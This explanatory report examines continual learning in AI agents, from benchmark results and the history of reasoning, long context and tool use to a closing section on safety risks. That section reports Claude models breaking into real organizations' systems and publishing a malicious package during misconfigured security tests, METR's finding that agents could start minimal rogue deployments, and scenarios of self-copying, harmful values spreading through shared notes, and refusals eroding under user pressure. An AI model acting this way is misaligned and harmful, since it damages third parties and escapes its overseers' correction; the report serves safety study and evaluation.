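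The ordinary sequences barely distinguished the memory designs, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs could pick up new lessons. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. A design that does well when its notes suit the next task can therefore still hurt performance on other tasks. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory designs need a better balance between plasticity and stable reuse.

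Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tested agents that write their own skill files. Each of five domains had 100 tasks, arranged from easy to hard so that skills from early tasks could help with later ones. The agents received feedback after every task. These are the gains in points out of 100, counting only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer both with its experience and without it:

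| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.6 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
| Finance | 8.2 | 12.4 | 2.2 |
| Law | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Office work | 12.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 8.8 | 7.5 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the largest average gain, but GPT-4o, by far the weakest model, gained more in three of the five domains. Opus 4.7 had the best average score when starting fresh and the smallest average gain.

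The skill files seem to have contributed little. In three domains, Guan and colleagues also tested the two stronger models with their history and feedback but no skill files. The average score was 46.9 starting fresh, 58.5 with history and feedback, and 58.2 with skill files added. Skill files helped with short answers that had to be exactly right, while history and feedback alone usually did better on open-ended work. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly found that learned skills helped on tasks with a clear procedure and sometimes hurt on open-ended ones. Its agents kept improving with outside feedback, but not when they judged their own work.

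GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so the number of skills an agent has saved is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

### Scores for newer models

None of the systems on the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard uses a model from the second half of 2026. Two other tests include newer ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. (A third benchmark, also abbreviated CL-bench, tests whether models can learn from material in their context windows.)

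The exam mainly compares agents that get one attempt at each level with agents that get feedback and a second attempt. The second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points. This improvement shows that agents can correct their work when told what is wrong with it, but it isn't the gain defined above, because an agent could fix its mistake and carry nothing forward to the next level.

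The research group Epoch AI comes closer to measuring gain with a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has a model play ten games while taking notes, and counts only the last two. Epoch compares the better of those two with the model's best result when it plays only two games. In July 2026, the extra practice either made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 improved by five objectives out of a possible 21 in one version of the test, and other leading models improved by two or three.

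That is fast progress, and Epoch reports that more capable models also took better notes, but these results come from only one game. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped partly because the model found a card that let it bypass much of the game's strategy, as the best human player had also done. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to test learning across the whole game. In a real job, a client might be delighted with such a shortcut, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model could learn the rest of the work.

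Two broader scorecards treat continual learning as one ability among many. The 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage, so its scores don't show whether GPT-5 was any closer to having this ability. A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists eight indicators of progress in overcoming AI's current limits, including continual learning after deployment and a few related indicators. Nobody appears to have published scores on either scorecard for the latest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

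### Does a system that learns one thing well learn everything well?

If continual learning were a single ability, the systems that gained most on one kind of work should tend to gain most on the others. No published study appears to report whether they do. A rough check is to rank the twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench by normalized gain on each series and compare the rankings. The average rank correlation across all 15 pairs of series is about 0.1, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

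Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad is the most extreme case. It had the largest gain of any system in the sales and disease series, but in poker it won only 115 big blinds (the game's standard bet) when it kept its notes, compared with 317 when it started each hand fresh. Its gain in the disease series is also misleading, because its estimates improved from a terrible starting point and were still the worst of the twelve, less accurate than giving every group the study's overall average.

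Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise. In the bug-fixing, disease and poker series, most gains were small and results varied widely between runs. Across the other three series, where systems clearly learned, the average correlation is about 0.5. This suggests that some systems are better learners in general, although part of the correlation comes from ACE ranking last in all three. The twelve systems also share only five models, so they are not independent.

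These series differ in subject but not in which component of continual learning they require. Asawa and colleagues come closer to separating the components by splitting each system's gain into two parts. One is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as the first against a new poker opponent, when the system has only its older lessons to rely on. The other is the gain on the problems that follow, when it can adapt. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on the first part but adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with full context gained almost nothing on the first part but had the second-highest score overall.

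For today's memory systems, applying old lessons to new conditions and adapting quickly therefore look like partly separate abilities. This gives only modest support to the view that continual learning is several partial capabilities, because every system on the leaderboard relies on context or notes. A method that updates a model's weights might improve both abilities at once, but nobody has yet tested one on these six series. The series also leave out personalization, which Asawa said is very hard to score reliably.

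## How reasoning, long context and tool use arrived

A few years ago, language models couldn't solve multi-step problems, read a whole book at once or operate other software. Critics often named these as the missing abilities, much as they now name continual learning. Developers have since added all three, and how they did so offers some evidence about how continual learning might arrive.

### Measuring suddenness

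The research group AI Impacts has studied how often technologies jump ahead of their past progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, compares each advance with the trend before it and expresses the difference in years:

years ahead = (new value − old value) / earlier progress per year − years since the old value

AI Impacts measured jumps in progress by how many years ahead of the previous trend they were. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than 10 years as substantial and more than 100 as large. It chose 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and found that ten events had caused large, clear ones. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in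 energy per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, was less than ten years ahead in image recognition, and no chess program from 1984 to 2018 was more than ten years ahead.

How far ahead of the trend a new value is depends heavily on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth rate had been rising.

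The sudden-arrival argument also depends on how many domains improved together and how long rivals took to catch up. The ten-year threshold is less useful here because large language models are less than ten years old.

### Reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, in a model's prompt. One test question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought six more. A model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers, but wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when they included the steps. Including the steps raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%.

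The record rose by only two points, since a specially trained version of GPT-3 had already reached 55%. The method didn't improve PaLM's score on one-step problems, and it slightly lowered the score of a small PaLM model. The written steps seemed to matter, since replacing them with a row of dots didn't raise scores.

More than two years later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason this way. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the model, o1, on 12 September, along with o1-preview, an early version that people could use immediately.

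| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics contest (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces, a programming contest (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, knowledge of 57 subjects (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The full o1 improved on GPT-4o more on AIME than on MMLU, only partly because MMLU had little room left for improvement. It made 72% fewer errors than GPT-4o on AIME and 23% fewer on MMLU. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

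OpenAI kept the details of its training secret, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar method. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the others:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A version trained only this way, with no human examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME and began to check its own work. The company attributes this partly to abilities latent in the pretrained model.

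GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 had scored zero on AIME, progress between them would have been only about 8 points a year. Four months after GPT-4o, the full o1 scored 65 points higher, which put it nearly eight years ahead of that pace.

Contest scores can rise steeply once a model passes a certain level, though, so a broader measure is useful. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining computation to match reasoning models on mathematics and science tests. If developers were increasing that computation about fourfold a year, the gain was worth

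log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years,

or about 1.3 years ahead after subtracting the four months. The tenfold figure is very uncertain, but it suggests a much smaller jump than the AIME scores do.

The improvement was broad but not universal. Epoch AI found essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked. Reasoning models barely improved at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. DeepSeek's final model made only modest gains in software engineering because slow tests had limited its training there. The company also had no reliable way to reward good writing.

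Rivals caught up quickly. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview model that it said matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a post from the same day, described it as weaker on other tasks. Its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement, and scored 79.8% on AIME. Its reinforcement learning probably cost only about $1 million, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*. But OpenAI had developed its method before announcing it, so its lead was longer than these dates imply.

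Models kept improving at mathematics. *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay from early 2025, notes that OpenAI's o3 gained another 20 points over o1 on contest problems. OpenAI also said that o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a test that earlier models could hardly do. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that no human mathematician had solved.

### Long context

GPT-3 had a context window of about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and a version of GPT-4 had 32,000 by mid-2023. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 reached 200,000 that November, and Google announced a million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024.

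From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the longest context windows doubled about every nine months. At that rate, Google's fivefold increase would have taken 1.7 years. It took three months, so Gemini was about 1.5 years ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI estimates that windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023, and Gemini was less than three months ahead of that faster trend. Alibaba's Qwen Turbo matched Gemini's million-token window after about nine months. OpenAI took 14 months and Anthropic took 18.

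Advertised size overstated what the models could do. Epoch AI combined two benchmarks to estimate the longest input on which each model still got 80% of answers right:

| Model | Release | Advertised window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
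| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

Llama 4 Scout had the largest window and by far the worst result. The better models improved quickly, although their windows weren't getting longer.

Progress since then has been uneven. In one common test, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages in a long conversation that fills its context window. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reported a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the website CodingFleet, GPT-5.5 then reached 74.0%, but Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, fell to 32.2%, so a new version can evidently lose an ability like this.

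Context windows also stopped growing. Gemini's window reached two million tokens in May 2024, but in a 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 models still had windows of about a million. At thirtyfold growth a year, Gemini's window would have reached 1.8 billion tokens by May 2026. Cost is one reason growth stopped. With Opus 5, rereading 900,000 stored tokens costs $0.45 per request, compared with $0.05 for 100,000. OpenAI's coding agent summarizes its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the model could hold nearly four times as much.

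Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* presented very long contexts as one route to continual learning, if context windows kept growing at even a fraction of their earlier pace. For now, that route depends more on how well models use a million tokens than on larger windows.

### Tool use

An early example of tool use was OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to search the web in 2021. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used a program to recalculate the equations in PaLM's written reasoning, which raised its score on the school problems from 56.9% to 58.6%. In 2023, Meta's Toolformer learned when to call programs such as a calculator. That June, OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets a model name a program and its inputs in a fixed format. Other software runs the program and adds the result to the model's context window. An agent repeats this cycle until it finishes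 a task.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could read screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, and OSWorld, which tests how well models use ordinary computer programs. The GPT-4 figure comes from *Teaching AI to reason*, the first OSWorld figure from the benchmark's creators, and the rest from the models' developers.

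| Date | Coding (%) | Computer use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before October | about 20 (GPT-4) | 12.2 (best model) |
| October 2024 | 49.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| January 2025 | 49.2 (DeepSeek-R1) | 38.1 (OpenAI's Operator) |
| May 2025 | 72.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| September 2025 | 77.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 61.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 80.8 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 72.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

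Models took roughly two years to go from 12% on OSWorld to the human level of about 72%. The benchmark's creators revised it in 2025, so later scores are only roughly comparable with earlier ones.

Tool use arrived as several abilities. In October 2024, one Claude model could fix about half the problems in a software test but complete only about a seventh of the tasks in a computer-use test. Coding scores also measure more than tool use, since *DeepSeek-R1* reports a coding score of 49.2% for a model that couldn't use search engines or calculators.

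The largest jump in computer use came with Operator, which was about four years ahead of the pace of progress over the previous six months. But it was only about seven months ahead if the starting point is the 22.0% that Claude scored when Anthropic allowed it more steps. Claude Sonnet 4 overtook Operator four months later.

### Comparing the three

| Ability | Release | Years ahead | What improved at once | Time until a rival matched it |
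|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1, September 2024 | 1.3 to 8 | Mathematics, code and science, but little in writing | 69 days for o1-preview's mathematics |
| Long context | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 0.2 to 1.5 | The amount of text a model accepts | About nine months |
| Tool use | Operator, January 2025 | 0.6 to 4 | Use of websites and computer programs | About four months |

These ranges are wide because each earlier trend is based on only a few models. Even so, reasoning fits the sudden-arrival argument much better than long context or tool use does. One training idea took models from failing most problems in a difficult contest to solving most of them, and it improved their programming and science at the same time. It also seems to have sped up later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of AI ability, reasoning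 models brought an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The same idea helped with long context and tool use. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason for up to 8,000 tokens before answering, the input length at which it scored 80% rose from about 2,300 tokens to 11,200. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train the model behind Operator. One advance can therefore improve several abilities that look separate, which is a problem for the view that continual learning will arrive piecemeal.

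However, the acceleration was less clear than the o1 results suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its general index to April 2024, five months before o1. Developers were also using more computation on each answer and more reinforcement learning, so the causes are hard to separate. Several smooth curves fit the data almost as well as a sudden break. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers easily.

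Fast copying also helps competitors more than it helps the people responsible for safeguards. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research group MIRI, estimates that the training computation needed to match an existing ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The first company with continual learning might soon lose its lead, and safety testers would then have several such systems to evaluate.

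### How well three cases predict a fourth

Three cases are very few. Suppose that we treated them as independent, counted all of them as gradual, and had no prior opinion about how common sudden arrivals are. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, would then give the next case a probability of being sudden of

(0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%.

If reasoning counts as sudden, the figure is 40%. Reinforcement learning contributed to all of the cases, so they aren't independent and provide even less evidence than these figures imply.

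This selection covers only abilities that critics once called missing and that developers then supplied within a few years, so it excludes any that are still missing. Other examples might have looked more sudden, such as neural networks overtaking hand-designed translation systems within a few years of 2014. AI Impacts instead selected trends that were likely to contain jumps, and still found that only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group says that no argument has convinced it to expect a large jump in AI, but it considers the question open.

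Continual learning might also differ because its gains could feed on themselves. A longer context window doesn't make itself longer, but a system that learns on the job could get more work, learn from it and improve again. Suppose an initial gain of 10 points produces a second gain that is a fraction f as large, which produces a third in the same proportion, and so on. The total is

10 / (1 − f).

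With f = 0.5 the total is 20 points, and with f = 0.9 it is 100. If f is 1 or more, the gains never shrink toward zero. Nobody has published an estimate of f for continual learning.

Patel expected diminishing returns from experience. He also pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people had predicted similar feedback loops from chatbot users' data and from training on model-written text, yet competition had only become fiercer.

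Those earlier loops are imperfect comparisons, because developers still had to train each new version of the model. A continual learner could keep improving after release, so measuring its lead at launch could badly understate the eventual jump. Reasoning improved fastest where a program could check the answers, and a learning loop would probably work best there too.

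## Which forms of learning the dangerous scenarios need

The risk that a breakthrough in continual learning would add depends on what learning each kind of disaster requires. An AI might have to learn almost as well as a person to survive for years outside its developer's control. Other scenarios could happen with the notes that agents already keep, and some harm requires no learning after release.

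*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of learning after release: in context, in storage such as notes and skill files, and in the system's parameters, which include the model's weights and the agent's structure. Ordinary chatbots have the first, and coding agents with skill files have the second. The third level excludes new versions that a developer deliberately releases, so Cursor's five-hour training cycle is a borderline case.

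### Harm within a single session

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

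Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, each run involved one copy of a model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models learned about their targets during a run but didn't need lessons from earlier runs. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. Copies of a frozen model have the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake without sharing any memory.

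The damage was limited, and the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions. The company found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond the exercise. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Such behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions with it.

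### Research that speeds itself up

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. These are the main steps, with a speed of 1 meaning research without AI help:

| Date in the story | How the AI learns | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain keeps improving Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day | 3 |
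| March 2027 | Agent-3 gains a long-term memory made of numbers | 4 |
| June 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-3 almost continuously | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 learns far more efficiently | 50 |

Agent-1 already speeds up research by 50%, although it is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. Agent-4 still uses about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain to learn the same amount. In this story, automated research therefore starts without efficient learning and produces it only late on.

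The speeds are guesses, and three months after publication the forecasters moved their central estimate for automated coding back by a year and a half. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 also suggests that the process can begin without humanlike learning. At minimum, the process needs a way for one AI researcher to build on another's results. Code, papers and experiment logs provide that, and the developer can train the next model on them. Learning on the job would help most with choosing which experiments to run, a skill that OpenBrain finds hard to train because feedback takes a long time.

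### Surviving outside a developer's control

OpenBrain's safety team concludes in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto other companies' servers and keep running there if it tried. The team is unsure how well it would do over the following weeks. Copying itself and operating for weeks afterwards may require very different amounts of learning.

METR has studied a real but more modest version of this danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge, which could include agents on the company's own computers. An AI can therefore probably start one with little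 or no continual learning. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, according to a passage quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

An AI system trying to keep its copies running while people hunted for it would need at least memory. Without it, the system would lose track of its copies between sessions and repeat the mistakes that had exposed them. Notes could serve as that memory, but they have helped much less with problems that call for a new method, and the system would keep facing such problems as the people hunting for it changed their tactics. It would also stop receiving new versions from its developer, so unless it could improve its own weights, defenders would soon have better models. Of the five scenarios, this one probably needs the most learning.

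A weaker form needs only text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes a threat that the writer Egg Syntax calls personality self-replication, in which an agent copies the files that define its behaviour and starts new agents from them. The agent would not have to steal weights, but it would need access to a model that could run the files.

### A plan that lasts for months

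In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI whose actions lead to human extinction. The main differences between Sable and current models are that Sable has a more humanlike long-term memory, so it can learn and remember things, and that it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. The story gives few details of how the memory works.

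A plan that runs across many sessions needs a record of what has already happened. Copies of a frozen model might all have the same goal, but without a record none could continue from where another stopped. Written notes could serve as that record, so the scenario doesn't strictly need a memory like Sable's. But the notes would have to stay accurate, and current models damage their own notes when they rewrite them repeatedly. The plan needs skill learning only if it includes work the model can't already do.

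### Goals that change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which a model's goals could change during use.

In the most obvious scenario, the job rewards the wrong behaviour. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits, but afterwards the model learns from whatever its work rewards, much as people paid by the hour may become less honest about their time. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. A developer that updates its model every day could include some training on good character each time, but researchers don't yet understand well how training on one task affects behaviour on others.

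A model could also change its goals by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for reinterpreting many separate values as cases of one simpler and broader value. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare. An AI might do it because two of its goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict, or because it faces a situation where nobody has worked out what people would want. With persistent memory, any conclusion it reached could affect every later session.

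The third way, spread between copies, needs the least learning. If several coding agents share a file of instructions, and one of them writes in it that finishing a job matters more than asking permission, every agent that opens the project will start from that idea without any change to its weights. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that values which favour gaining influence are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on. Adele Lopez has documented some indirect evidence of spread in chatbot characters called "spiral personas", which persuade users to bring them up in other chats and post prompts for them online. Agents with a shared memory would not need people to spread their values in this way.

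### The scenarios compared

The table shows the minimum that each scenario seems to need from the four components of continual learning. The entries are judgements based on these cases, and the entries for an AI that must keep operating outside its developer's control are the least certain.

| Scenario | Memory across sessions | Skill learning in use | Personalization | Protection against forgetting |
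|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm within one session | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI research that speeds itself up | Shared records of results | Helpful, but new versions can supply the skills | Not needed | Not needed during use |
| An AI sustaining itself outside control | Needed to last, perhaps not to start | Probably needed to last | Not needed | Needed if it updates its own weights |
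| A long plan across many sessions | Needed, and has to stay accurate | Depends on the plan | Not needed | Not needed if the plan is in notes |
| Goals that change after release | Shared notes may be enough | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, and its absence can cause the change |

Memory appears in four of the five rows, usually in a weak form that agents already have. Skill learning, the component that Patel's video editor most clearly lacks, affects how far a scenario could go more than whether it could begin.

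Protection against forgetting is unusual because its absence can be dangerous. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. A model that learns quickly and forgets easily might stop refusing harmful requests as it gets better at its job. In this respect, incomplete continual learning could be riskier than the complete form.

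### Bounded, readable and shared updates

Two systems with the same components can carry very different risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* attributes much of the difference to three properties of their updates, each of which is a matter of degree.

Updates are bounded if the system can't drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A coding agent with one page of notes is tightly bounded, while a model that retrains all its weights every night might not be. Updates are readable if people can see what the system has learned. When copies of a system share updates, a mistake by one copy can affect all the others. The worst combination is updates that are unbounded, unreadable and shared by many copies, because nobody could easily detect a bad lesson or remove it.

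*AI 2027* shows why a developer might give up readability. A model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens can pass on only

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

of information with each token it writes. Passing on its internal numbers directly could carry over a thousand times as much. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain therefore adopts a memory made of numbers, and some of its memory banks serve every agent that a company uses. The scenario's authors write that their story would be more optimistic if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest English at that point.

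Readable notes have weaknesses too. They are easy to copy, and reading one doesn't always reveal its effect. In one experiment, harmless-looking skill files made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. But people can delete a note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights. Readable memory could also improve safety by letting people check what an agent has learned and helping it explain its past actions. If methods for teaching skills during use also work for teaching good behaviour, developers could correct a fault soon after it appears.

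Companies may keep their least bounded systems for internal use and sell tested snapshots. That would protect the public from some risks but concentrate the others inside the developers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to the British testing institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only releases to outside customers, so the British still don't know about Agent-3 in May 2027, two months after OpenBrain built it. Competition could instead push companies to sell their less bounded systems, especially if someone released an open model with unbounded updates that worked much better.

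### What tests before release can still show

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's answer to a request x as a draw from

p(· | z, x),

where z is the system's internal state, including its weights and memory. In a frozen system, z never changes, so a test at release applies to every user for as long as the developer sells that version. If a million users each have a system with its own memory, there may be a million different states by the end of the first day. No scenario in the table needs personalization, but it makes testing much harder.

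Ordinary use alone can make the tests out of date. Suppose a coding assistant refuses some requests, and 98 of every 100 users who object have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will learn to give way, which helps the 98 but also the two without a legitimate reason. Oxford AIGI describes this kind of drift, as well as an assistant that learns about software attacks from honest security researchers. Even if a developer removed dangerous material from the training data, the model could still learn it later.

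Testing the system after every update would be too expensive. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting it through long periods of simulated use before release, and pausing its learning at intervals to test it. Developers could then use the results to predict how a deployed system will change. This would work only if similar experiences usually lead to similar behaviour. If a 0.1% difference between two copies doubled every day, it would reach about 100% after ten days. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would keep predictions useful for only about three more days. A system might also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, so even if every test run ended well, a deployed system could still settle into a harmful one. Nobody yet knows how often real systems behave in these ways.

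Simulated experience may also be a poor substitute for real experience. Mallen notes that testers could fill a system's memory with months of invented records, but would find it much harder to reproduce the way real events lead to one another. Possible remedies include limits on how far a system may drift before someone retests it, logs of what it has learned, and an automatic pause when its behaviour becomes hard to predict. Many alignment methods also assume that the model stays the same, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference talk.

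Even with frozen models, Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. But because the weights hadn't changed, its researchers could rerun the same models from chosen points in the record and see what would have made them stop. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a model changed every hour, researchers would need a saved copy from the hour of the incident to investigate it this way.

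### Warning signs, and who would notice them

Safety researchers disagree widely about how these risks will develop. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports nine people's answers to a 2026 survey, though not all of them answered every question. On 15 of the 18 numerical questions, the answers fell on both sides of the midpoint. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

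| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will continual learning agents be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 gave it less than 50% |
| Will the first AI able to do most jobs, or most paid work, be a continual learner? | 4 of 6 gave it more than 50% |
| Will language models that learn continually reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected it |
| Will reflection change the goals of early, highly capable ones significantly? | 3 of 7 expected it |

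With only seven answers, one person changing their answer would move the result by 14 percentage points, so these figures mainly show a lack of consensus. Everyone agreed that continual learning would give people more opportunities to deliberately train a model to behave harmfully. One respondent thought continual learning might be much closer than the survey implied, since agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

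Some evidence supports the hopeful view that partial forms of continual learning give people time to prepare. METR found that agents could plausibly start minimal rogue deployments, but it did not yet expect them to be able to sustain robust ones. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour involved and tightened its monitoring. Most memory in current agents is still text, which people can inspect while they develop better methods.

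A system can cross a dangerous threshold without any obvious breakthrough. Suppose that each agent with a harmful value passes it on to an average of r others through shared notes, then loses it when somebody clears its memory. If r is 0.8, a hundred affected agents fall to about 11 after ten rounds. If r is 1.2, they grow to about 620. A change that a company would probably announce as a convenience, such as letting more teams share a memory bank, could be enough to raise r from 0.8 to 1.2.

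The incidents also show how easily people can miss a warning. Anthropic found the January break-in only in August, and started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Gradual progress therefore helps only if developers know which changes should prompt them to reassess the risks. Good times to do so are when agents start sharing memory between teams or customers, when they start storing it in a form people can't read, and when their weights begin to change between safety tests.
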